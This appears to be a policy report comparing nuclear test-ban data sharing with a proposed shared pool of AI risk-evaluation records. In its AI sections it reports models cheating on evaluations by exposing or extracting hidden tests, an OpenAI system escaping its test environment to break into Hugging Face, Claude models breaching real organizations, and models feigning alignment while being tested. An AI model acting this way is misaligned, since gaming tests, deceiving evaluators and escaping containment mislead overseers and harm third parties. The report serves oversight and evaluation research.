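On 8 August 2019, an explosion at Nyonoksa, a naval test range on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five nuclear engineers and two military personnel. Russia said the accident involved an isotope power source. In October, Thomas DiNanno, the American official who would accuse China in 2026, told a UN committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Neither government described the explosion as a nuclear weapon test.

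Three of the treaty's seismic stations and one infrasound station detected the explosion. Other countries needed readings from radionuclide stations to learn what had escaped into the air. Two of the nearest of these stations, at Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting two days after the explosion. Two more, much farther east at Zalesovo and Bilibino, stopped on 13 August.

Russia's operators reported technical failures to the CTBTO in Vienna. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister, said instead that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident should have nothing to do with the CTBTO. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, avoided a public quarrel. On 20 August he announced that Zalesovo and Bilibino were working again and sending their stored readings, and he praised the Russian operators' cooperation. Russia eventually resumed sending data from the other stations too.

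No public evidence proves that Russia cut the stations off deliberately, and outages are common. In 2024 the network's noble-gas systems supplied about 87 percent of the data they should have, and its particle samplers supplied about 96 percent. In 2025 the CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or might soon fail, in countries including Canada, Japan and Russia.

Still, four failures in one country within a week of a radioactive accident there would be an unlikely coincidence. The stations stopped on two different dates, which makes a single fault in a shared connection a less likely explanation. Ryabkov's argument also fits poorly with the operators' explanation, because Russia would not have needed to defend its right to withhold data if the equipment had broken.

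How much data other countries lose in such a case depends on what has stopped. If only a station's connection fails, it keeps taking samples and the readings arrive late. But if it stops drawing air through its filter, nobody can collect the missing sample later. Norway had its own equipment near the Russian border and found traces of radioactive iodine, though it could not link them to the accident. A distant state that depended on the shared data could only wait for the Russian stations to start reporting again.

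China's stations also had frequent interruptions in 2019, and the Chinese part of the network is still incomplete. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, reported that nearly half of China's stations lacked certification. The CTBTO certified one more in 2025. If the treaty entered into force, it would oblige host countries to transmit data, but a host determined to hide something could still unplug a station.

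Other gaps are due to poverty. The treaty requires each host country to pay to run its auxiliary seismic stations, and the CTBTO acknowledges that this is a serious problem for developing countries whose stations are not part of a larger network with a maintenance programme. The auxiliary stations supplied about 84 percent of their expected data in 2024. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help pay for repairs. In 2025, stations in Indonesia came back into operation, while others in Bangladesh, Senegal and Sri Lanka needed work to keep them stable. These gaps also affect richer countries, because a station that is out of service may be the closest one to the next suspicious event.

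### What the great powers know and others do not

The shared system also does not equalize what governments learn from their own sensors and intelligence. In May 2019, Robert Ashley, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said that Russia had probably broken its testing moratorium with low-yield tests at Novaya Zemlya. Russia denied it, and the CTBTO said its network had detected nothing unusual. A small state could not have settled the matter even with an excellent data centre, because the alleged tests might have been too small for the network to detect.

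Giovannini thinks that states' own monitoring systems could overtake the shared one. Members cannot add new technologies to the shared network until the treaty enters into force, while states can improve their own systems whenever they like. Her main example is satellites, which the negotiators thought too expensive. Commercial satellite pictures have since become cheap and common. Small governments can buy them too, so this change may narrow the gap in one respect, provided they have someone who can interpret the pictures.

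A few states have no right to the shared data because they have not signed the treaty. They include Bhutan, Mauritius and South Sudan, as well as India, Pakistan and North Korea, which have all tested nuclear weapons. Pakistan has attended CTBTO meetings as an observer since 1998, and its scientists have taken part in courses and conferences. Excluding non-signatories gives them a reason to join. Before Cuba signed in 2021, its science minister said that access to the data would strengthen the country's earthquake warning system.

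### The case for opening the data

Scientists and the public have much less access than governments do. Researchers must apply for data through the CTBTO's virtual Data Exploitation Centre and state their purpose, and staff assess each request. Access is free but covers only specific data. The CTBTO has signed 225 contracts for this access since 2011, with researchers from 33 countries. At the end of 2025, 28 were active, covering only 60 users in 13 countries.

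Governments have relaxed the rules before. They originally reserved the data for verifying the test ban, but after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 they agreed to let tsunami warning organizations use some of it on a trial basis, despite concerns about confidentiality and whether the treaty allowed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States accepted wider civil and scientific use in 2005. By the end of 2025, 22 states had signed tsunami warning agreements.

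The best argument for making all the data public is that outside scientists have often corrected mistakes. University seismologists helped refute the Kara Sea accusation and the claims about North Korea in 2010, partly with recordings from open stations. If all the network's recordings were public, a government with no analysts of its own could draw on far more independent work. Journalists could ask local seismologists to check an official claim, and anyone could see if a station stopped sending data.

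Giovannini discusses the more radical option of separating the monitoring network from the treaty until the treaty enters into force, and running the network as an independent observatory. Universities, companies and non-governmental organizations could take part, and the observatory could adopt new technologies without waiting for all 44 required ratifications. She warns that the change could weaken the treaty, set a bad precedent and produce an observatory "for rich nations only". That last risk is serious because a body without the treaty's guarantee of equal access could start charging for data or favouring its largest donors.

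Full publication has other possible drawbacks. Host countries might send less data if anyone could study recordings of their mines and military ranges, and no treaty now in force obliges them to send any. Publication would also remove one benefit of signing the test-ban treaty. Amateur analysts might raise false alarms, though more people could also correct them.

Another objection to publishing the data is that a state planning a secret test could use them to study the network's weaknesses. This objection is weak because Russia, China and the United States already receive all the data. It is a better argument for withholding the data from North Korea, which does not receive them.

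Publishing the recordings after a delay would avoid some of these problems. Signatories would still get the data first, and anyone planning a test would not learn immediately which stations were out of order. The recordings would come too late for a fast-moving crisis, but many disputes develop slowly. The United States made its accusation about June 2020 more than five years later, so even with a two-year delay, any seismologist could have had the network's recordings by then.

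### Who pays

The CTBTO's budgets from 1997 to 2025 totaled about $3.1 billion, according to the document it prepared for the 2025 conference on bringing the treaty into force. About 80 percent went to verification, including $558 million for installing and upgrading stations. Giovannini, citing CTBTO sources, wrote that building and running the monitoring network had cost nearly $1 billion by 2021, compared with initial estimates of roughly $80 million.

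The 2026 budget is about $139 million, the same as in 2025, so after inflation it will buy somewhat less.

A small state pays almost nothing towards test-ban monitoring. Contributions are based on the UN scale, which runs from 0.001 percent for the members least able to pay, such as Tonga, to 22 percent for the United States. Of the 2026 budget, that is about $1,400 for Tonga and $31 million for the United States. The scale caps the share of least developed countries at 0.01 percent, or about $14,000. Actual bills are slightly higher because signatories also cover the shares of UN members that have not signed.

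Tonga pays $1,400 a year for access to a system that costs a hundred thousand times as much. The fee therefore does little to explain why 34 states had no access in 2025. A state must also pay its own analyst, whose salary is a larger expense than the fee.

The system's dependence on a few large contributors is a bigger financial problem. In 2007 the United States owed $38 million and lost its vote in the CTBTO (The Washington Times, 2007). The organization warned that it could not complete the network without the money and that other countries might also stop paying.

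Payments have recently fallen again. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had collected about 84 percent of that year's contributions, compared with about 95 percent a year earlier, leaving a shortfall of roughly $22 million. The year-end edition of CTBTO's *Status of Assessed Contributions* (2026) lists 104 states that had paid in full, including Russia but not the United States. The United States had probably paid part of its bill, because its share is larger than the whole shortfall. By 23 August 2026, only 95 states had paid that year's contribution in full, according to a later edition of the same document (2026). The United States, Russia and China were not among them, though China had paid part, and all three still had four months to pay in full.

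Support for small states is particularly vulnerable because much of it comes from voluntary donations. The EU and Monaco contribute to the data-centre initiative. Signatories also gave up $12.4 million of an earlier budget surplus, of which $9.9 million went to maintaining stations and $2.3 million to training and related help. Support could also be cut if a large contributor stopped paying. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported that the chemical weapons organization in The Hague was short of a quarter of its budget, largely because of missing American payments, and planned to pause activities including training and technical help for member states.

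### What a state without analysts gains

A government that has an account but no seismologist can still read the IDC's bulletins. For a large explosion such as North Korea's in 2017, it would quickly learn where and when the event happened and how big it was, without trusting the accuser or the accused. Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Germany, at the 2025 conference, called the monitoring system a "smoke detector" that benefits signatories and non-signatories alike. News of a large test would certainly reach non-signatories, but a signatory can also ask the IDC for a special study or expert help.

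For a disputed event, the government could turn to another state's analysts. This is safer than relying on a great power's secret intelligence, because other signatories have the same recordings and can catch mistakes. If Norwegian analysts misread a seismogram, Chinese and South African analysts could point out the error. The government would benefit even if it could never have found the mistake itself.

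The Lop Nor case offers some evidence that such helpers can be independent. Norway is an American ally, yet NORSAR did not endorse the American accusation. But this is only one case, and other allies might be less frank, so a cautious government would compare findings from states on different sides of the dispute.

Neighbouring countries could also share an analyst. The University of the West Indies serves most of the English-speaking Caribbean, so Jamaica's neighbours could plausibly ask its Earthquake Unit for advice. If they have all signed the treaty, they are entitled to the same data, so they could do this without passing confidential recordings to an outsider.

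A government that relies on others' analysis but cannot follow it at all has to choose whom to believe on political grounds, much as it would without the data. It needs at least one person who can ask which stations the analysts used and whether an earthquake would explain the signals equally well. A geophysicist who spends most of the week on local earthquakes could do this, and would cost much less than a full data centre. The government would have to find that person and a foreign partner before a crisis, because otherwise the first detailed analysis it receives may come from the accuser.

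## What a shared pool of AI assessment data would contain and who would supply it

A geophysicist in a small state's earthquake service can question a foreign analysis by checking the recordings behind it. A colleague who wanted to question an AI company's account of its own model would usually have little more than the company's conclusions, and would first need to know which records to ask for.

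A company might report that its new model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks and conclude that the model adds little to the risk of a serious cyberattack. That conclusion could be wrong even if the figure is accurate. To judge the conclusion, a government would need at least eight kinds of record.

### The records behind a finding

| Record | What a government could not check without it |
|---|---|
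| Tasks | Whether the 100 tasks resemble what real attackers do |
| Exact model version | Whether the company tested the model it released or uses itself |
| Harness | Whether poor tools or a short memory held the model back |
| Elicitation effort | How hard the evaluators tried to get the model's best performance |
| Transcripts | Why the model failed the other 88 tasks |
| Scoring rules | Whether a nearly complete attack counted as a failure |
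| Number of runs | Whether the score came from one attempt per task or from many |
| Discarded runs | Whether the evaluators left out results that would have changed the score |

A company usually wants its product to score well, but on a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score supports its claim that the product is safe. An evaluator can get a low score without falsifying anything, by giving the model poor tools and a single attempt at each task. Records of the test harness and of the evaluators' efforts to draw out the model's abilities would show whether this had happened. They should cover the instructions the evaluators tried, the computing time they allowed, and any extra training they gave the model for such tasks.

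Transcripts would probably be the most informative records, because a score counts all failures alike. If a model failed 88 hacking tasks, the transcripts might show that it lacked the skill in 50, refused to take part in 20, and lost its connection to the target computer in 18. Only the first 50 would be evidence of weak hacking ability.

A transcript can still mislead if the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved differently because of it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects outside evaluators to be able to notice when a test has failed, for instance because a model only pretended to share its developer's aims.

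The exact version matters because companies keep changing their models and may add safeguards before release. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that a developer may set a model that is good at hacking to refuse hacking requests from the general public. A test of the public version would then mostly measure refusals. The pool could tell versions apart without holding the models, using only a fingerprint of each one, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file does.

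Evaluators discard some runs for good reasons, such as a server crash. A government could not tell these from runs discarded merely because their results were inconvenient unless the pool included every run and the reason for each exclusion.

The tasks may be the hardest records to share. Sharing a seismic recording with another state doesn't reduce its value, but a test can lose its value once its questions circulate, because companies may train their models on them. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with a US government centre. Scale does not publish the questions, to prevent companies from training models on them.

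Some findings do not rest mainly on test scores. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that argued Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development (METR 2026). When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, the unpublished evidence consisted of existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. A pool could hold the documents and answers, and perhaps notes of the interviews, but a reader in another country couldn't ask the employees follow-up questions.

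Even complete records would have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the specific settings tested. A state could confirm that a model completed only 12 of the 100 tasks and still not know how it would behave in a real attack. Seismology has less of this problem because its stations record the event itself.

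A small version of one part of the pool already exists. In Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which is open to the public, teams write programs to predict whether an AI system answered a given question correctly. They can train these programs on a public dataset of recorded results. Researchers can evidently collect and publish results for individual questions, but the results in this dataset come from ordinary benchmarks and do not include the records behind a company's claim about a dangerous ability.

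### Why self-made records are weaker than seismic ones

Monitoring stations that the tester does not control can detect an underground nuclear explosion. An AI test, however, leaves only the records that the developer, or an evaluator it has let in, decides to save, so the company making a claim would supply most of the evidence for checking it.

Evaluators could sign transcripts digitally, as the test ban's stations sign their data. A signature would show that nobody had altered a transcript afterwards, but not that the company had deposited every transcript. Other countries could see the gap in the data when Russian stations stopped transmitting after the Nyonoksa explosion, but a company could withhold a test run without leaving a gap.

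Companies could make selective reporting harder by announcing and numbering each series of test runs before it starts, so that they would have to explain any missing number. But a company could still run the tests privately first and announce only the series it expected to go well, or never test for a dangerous ability at all.

Records from a single source can also share the same error, as Andlantis's seismic recordings did in the 2024 exercise. If a fault in a company's harness affected all its runs, a government might find traces of the fault in the transcripts but would have no outside records to compare them with.

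### What outsiders can observe for themselves

Large data centres are the easiest part of AI to see from a distance. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, notes that the computing power used to train the most capable models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Other governments can therefore learn something from satellite images, electricity use and the chip trade.

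A state can't learn much about another state's AI models without that state's cooperation. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that a state acting alone can make out the broad shape of another's activities, such as its investment in computing or power, but can't reliably get detailed knowledge of its computations. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even tamper-detecting power meters attached to the chips could not show what the chips were computing.

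Monitoring of this kind could help expose a state that denied training a large model, but it could not check a claim that a model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks. Tests generally use far less computing power than training, so monitors might not notice them. A developer can also rent computers in another country.

Incidents are closer to seismic evidence because they can leave traces outside the developer's control. In July 2026 an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organizations during cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An organization that suffers a break-in may have its own logs, which the developer cannot withdraw.

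But incident reports are poor evidence that a model is safe. They cover only the failures that somebody noticed and chose to report, and a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet. A company's staff may also know of failures that were never disclosed outside the company. The EU now has an anonymous whistleblower tool for them, and a separate complaints channel for companies that build on another firm's model. Both lead to EU authorities, which have no evident obligation to share what they learn with other governments.

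The best counterpart to an independent sensor is a test that outsiders run on a model already on the market. Scale tested about 30 leading models on DualChem without relying on developers' accounts of their own tests. It found that the best model answered about 67 percent of the questions correctly, and that models often answered even when they recognized that a question might have a harmful use.

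The US standards agency, NIST, started a programme in July 2026 that might let small states commission such tests. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, outside organizations can submit their own datasets and tasks and receive measurements of how leading models perform on them. These measurements may contain much less information than full transcripts. Anyone who accepts the rules can participate, so a university in a small state could presumably apply. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

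Outside tests are least useful for the models that most worry governments. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic had limited its Mythos model to selected partners and Britain's AI Security Institute was the only European authority that had tested it directly. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only internally unless the company agrees.

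The exception is a model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Anyone with enough computers can run an exact copy and keep every transcript. But few small states have many computers. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* cites figures for the 500 largest known computing clusters in 2025. The United States had 75 percent of their computing power, China had 15 percent, and all other countries together had 10 percent.

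### Who shares what today

Companies and public bodies already share a good deal of information about AI risk, but the recipients vary.

| Arrangement | What outsiders receive | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | The developer's own account of capabilities, risks and tests | Everyone |
| Reviews by METR | Unpublished documents, answers and interviews, and sometimes access to internal models | METR, which publishes its conclusions |
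| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Access to internal systems | Six METR employees, who can publish findings |
| EU information requests | Documents and answers about safety | The EU's AI Office |
| Network of national AI institutes | Evaluation methods and good practice | Ten members, which also publish guidance |
| UN scientific panel | A scientific assessment, based heavily on developers' evidence | Every government |

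A system card is a document a developer publishes about a model. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, notes that system cards have become widespread among leading companies since 2019 and regularly cover risks and evaluation practices. A small state can read them as soon as a great power can. But the developer decides what goes in, and a card does not replace the transcripts it is based on.

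Outside evaluators see more. For METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the reasoning the models wrote out while working. METR wrote a private report for each company. According to METR's own account, which Backlist reposted as *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then approved which unpublished evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control over the public report. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for its work, but companies have given it access and free use of their models.

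METR has kept publishing since then, and lists two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, dated 20 October and 5 November. On 22 October it reported on a test of OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by OpenAI's own AI agents. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI apparently didn't know about these weaknesses, so it could hardly have reported them in a system card.

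The closest precedent for a shared examination of raw records followed the Hugging Face break-in. METR and Redwood Research documented the incident, and on 26 August METR published an investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. An outsider could hardly study that reasoning without records that OpenAI held. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR's proposed method for such investigations includes examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. Other governments can't repeat the investigation, although they can read the report.

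In September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes working with an outside auditor or evaluator. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and practitioners call for several evaluation organizations in each company, openness about their access and methods, and no significant business ties between evaluator and company.

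Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, did not obviously meet the last condition, because the two companies had run a joint business group since December 2025. On 15 October Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

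CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI was still finalizing its contracts with assessors at about the same time. OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the case may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators such as METR, which relies partly on interviews.

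The EU is the main example of a public authority that can demand records. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it can request technical documentation, run its own evaluations, order changes and issue fines. Three months earlier, the EU relied on companies to volunteer access.

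The AI Office sent its first formal requests that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, while others, sent to more than 30 companies, covered training data. The European Commission has not publicly named the companies that received the safety questions. If the Commission finds their answers insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself.

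A small state in the EU therefore has an office that can demand records on its behalf, while a small state elsewhere has no such office, and the procedure Mondaq describes has no provision for giving it a copy of the answers. The EU's rules are also vague about the position of outside evaluators. A voluntary code of practice calls for "appropriate" access to models, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it does not define the term. They found that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the code and Meta has not, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

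Governments also cooperate through a network of AI institutes from ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members have tested AI models together, mainly to improve their methods. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network helps countries learn to evaluate models, much as the CTBTO's training helps seismologists, but it gives them no right to see developers' records. When Scale AI became an outside evaluator for the US institute in 2025, developers could choose whether to share their test results with the network, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*.

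The UN's scientific panel on AI serves the widest group of governments. It has 40 members and published a preliminary report in July 2026, which Secretary-General António Guterres described as "available to every government" (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). A fuller report is due in 2027. The panel has a scientific role, not a regulatory one, and must rely on evidence that others produce. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026), object that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. The criticism is fair, although the panel may have had few alternatives, since it describes the institutions for independent risk assessment as "embryonic" in its report.

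### Proposals that borrow from arms control

Several researchers have drawn on nuclear and chemical treaties to propose ways for states to monitor AI. Most proposals concern chips, electricity and training runs, and the information would usually go to an inspectorate or another central body.

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, comes closest to copying the test ban's network. It examines 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database at Uppsala University. In two-party treaties, the parties almost always inspected each other, while treaties with many members used an institution's inspectors nearly half the time. Those institutions also relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often.

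They therefore propose a new organization whose Global AI Monitoring Network would collect data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing use, along with any measurements companies volunteered. Inspectors would follow up anomalies. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge automatically, because states rarely accuse a violator backed by a great power. This could particularly help small states, which would not have to make the accusation themselves.

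The data would go first to the new organization's inspectorate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend sharing information among states to build trust, but they do not propose a rule entitling every member to all the data. Most of the data would not help a state check a risk finding, because apart from what companies volunteered, the network would show only where the computers were and how heavily their owners used them.

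The Oxford study gives states a larger role. Harack and colleagues define verification as a process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. In one type of agreement they examine, a state shares its knowledge of AI risks with another. They think states could verify such an agreement today, provided the sender finds the risk of misuse tolerable. This is close to the purpose of an assessment data pool, but a transfer that depends on the sender's agreement is weaker than a right that every member holds.

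For rules on what data centres may compute, the study's summary describes a different approach, in which states would install special verification hardware and build a jointly verified data centre to run computations that protect private data. According to the summary, this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Such a system would let a state confirm a particular claim without seeing everything behind it, but an analyst who wanted to use the raw records to answer a new question would need a different system.

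The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which developers would notify their own government, or an international body it had designated, before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check for this notification before providing the computers. Only that government or body would be sure to receive the information, and it could not include test results for the finished model because the notification would come before training.

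Krawec compares 24 verification tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency with possible uses in AI. One of these uses is a database of news reports, patents, company announcements and other published material, which would be open to every state and to the public. Researchers could build it without the consent of governments or developers, but it would contain only what had already been published or leaked. Krawec also considers detailed lists of the hardware in data centres, which would go confidentially to a central authority that does not yet exist.

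Earlier studies mostly examined what AI treaties could learn from arms control in general. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, included the test ban's sensors among his cases but drew his lessons for AI mainly from the inspection of chips. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, examined five arrangements, but not the test ban. One of the five, the Biological Weapons Convention, shows the risk for any pool that depends on what members choose to submit. It relied on voluntary information, had no inspections, and failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme that defectors eventually exposed.

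A pool that gave every member the records behind a risk finding is an extrapolation from these proposals. Its rule of equal access would come from the test ban, and its contents would be the kinds of evidence that METR and the EU's AI Office already seek from companies. Evaluators, more than arms-control specialists, would have to work out how to collect transcripts and how to make companies hand over discarded runs.

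Different records would probably come from different suppliers. National institutes and universities could contribute their own tests of released models without waiting for a treaty, and open-weight models would be the easiest to start with. Records of unreleased models would have to come from the companies. A law like the EU's might compel companies to submit them, or evaluators might refuse to work without permission to deposit them in the pool. METR's position at Anthropic suggests that a company will show a good deal to six people from an organization it has chosen, but a pool would also have to give access to governments the company had not chosen.

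## Re-analysing an AI risk finding from shared records

No government has a shared pool of AI risk records yet, but published evaluations show roughly what an analyst could do with one. Much as a national data centre does with a seismogram, the analyst would repeat the measurement, change the assumptions behind it, and see which of them the conclusion depends on.

### Reworking the hacking claim

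The company whose model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks concluded that the model adds little to the risk of a serious cyberattack. Nobody can measure that directly, so the analyst has to replace it with something measurable, such as the share of similar tasks the model can complete with standard hacking tools and one attempt at each. The state also has to decide what share would worry it, and should do so before anyone opens the transcripts. Otherwise it may be tempted to pick a threshold that gives the answer it wants. In this example, it settles on 25 percent.

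The analyst then reads the transcripts and rescores the runs. Of the 88 failures, 20 were refusals and 18 were lost connections, and the analyst tries several ways of counting these.

| Treatment of refusals and lost connections | Success rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count both as failures | 12 of 100 (12%) | 7% to 20% |
| Leave out lost connections | 12 of 82 (15%) | 9% to 24% |
| Leave out both | 12 of 62 (19%) | 11% to 31% |
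| Count both as successes | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40% to 60% |

The intervals account for chance in a sample of this size. They apply to the hacking that worries the state only if the tasks are a fair sample of it, and the analyst has to read the tasks to judge that. The last row is an upper limit, because the model very probably would not have completed all 38 of the tasks in question.

Which row to use depends on the attacker the state has in mind. Refusals would hinder an ordinary member of the public, so the second row is the fairest for that attacker, and its whole interval lies below the 25 percent threshold. Refusals would not hinder someone who had stolen the model or found a way around its safeguards, so the third row is better in that case, though it assumes that the tasks the model refused were no harder or easier than the rest. Its interval runs from 11 to 31 percent, so the state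 cannot tell from the records whether the model is above the threshold.

The state now needs to request new runs for only 38 of the 100 tasks, the ones that ended in a refusal or a lost connection. These runs would use a version of the model that does not refuse.

### How to count cheating

In a real evaluation, scoring can matter far more than this. METR often describes a model's ability by its 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

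METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code into its interim submissions that exposed information about the hidden tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's calculated time horizon depends on how METR treats such runs.

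| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row runs from under two working days to more than five years of full-time work, which is too wide to be useful.

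An invented example shows why the scoring rule matters so much. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person about 20 hours. It succeeds honestly at three, fails honestly at two and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30 percent, and the time horizon must be shorter than 20 hours. If the analyst excludes the tasks where the model cheated, the rate is 3 of 5, or 60 percent, and the horizon must be longer than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80 percent and the horizon is longer still.

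A state with the transcripts could judge each of the five runs separately. It might find that in two of them the model wrote a working solution before it searched for the hidden tests. If the state counts those two as honest successes, the success rate becomes 5 of 10 and the horizon is about 20 hours. It should also read some of the runs that METR accepted as honest, because METR may have missed some cheating.

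The state could also choose a rule that suits its own concern. A government that wants to know how much honest programming a model can do should count cheating as failure. A government worried about hacking has more reason to care about the cheating, since breaking into a hidden test suite is hacking on a small scale. But it would do better to report those runs separately than to count them as successes, because an exploit that took the model ten minutes does not show that it could do a week's programming.

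When METR excluded the runs in which the model cheated, it had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The transcripts can't show whether the model would have solved those tasks honestly. To find out, a state would need new runs with the bugs fixed, and perhaps with different instructions, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats.

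METR did not consider any of its three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other test scores OpenAI had shared. A state with every transcript from METR's own test would therefore lack some of the evidence for them.

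Scoring is likely to become more contentious. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer measurements and describes the models' abilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. People have to judge whether a research design is any good, and they may disagree, whereas a computer can check whether a program runs. Records are particularly valuable for such tasks because a state could give the same designs to its own experts without running the model again.

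### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that a player has to work out without instructions. It does not test for anything dangerous, but its results show how much a harness can change a score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two headline scores for the same model on the same games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

The lower score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The higher score comes from a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

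The two headline scores also come from different reasoning-effort settings, which control how much reasoning the model produces before it acts. To isolate the effect of the harness, an analyst has to compare scores at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
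| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The harness with OpenAI's features adds at least 36 percentage points and was cheaper to run at every level of effort. Reasoning effort makes a large difference in the standard harness and hardly any in the other. Oddly, the model in the standard harness scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. An analyst should look into this, since they might find a reason in the transcripts, and repeating the runs would show whether it was chance.

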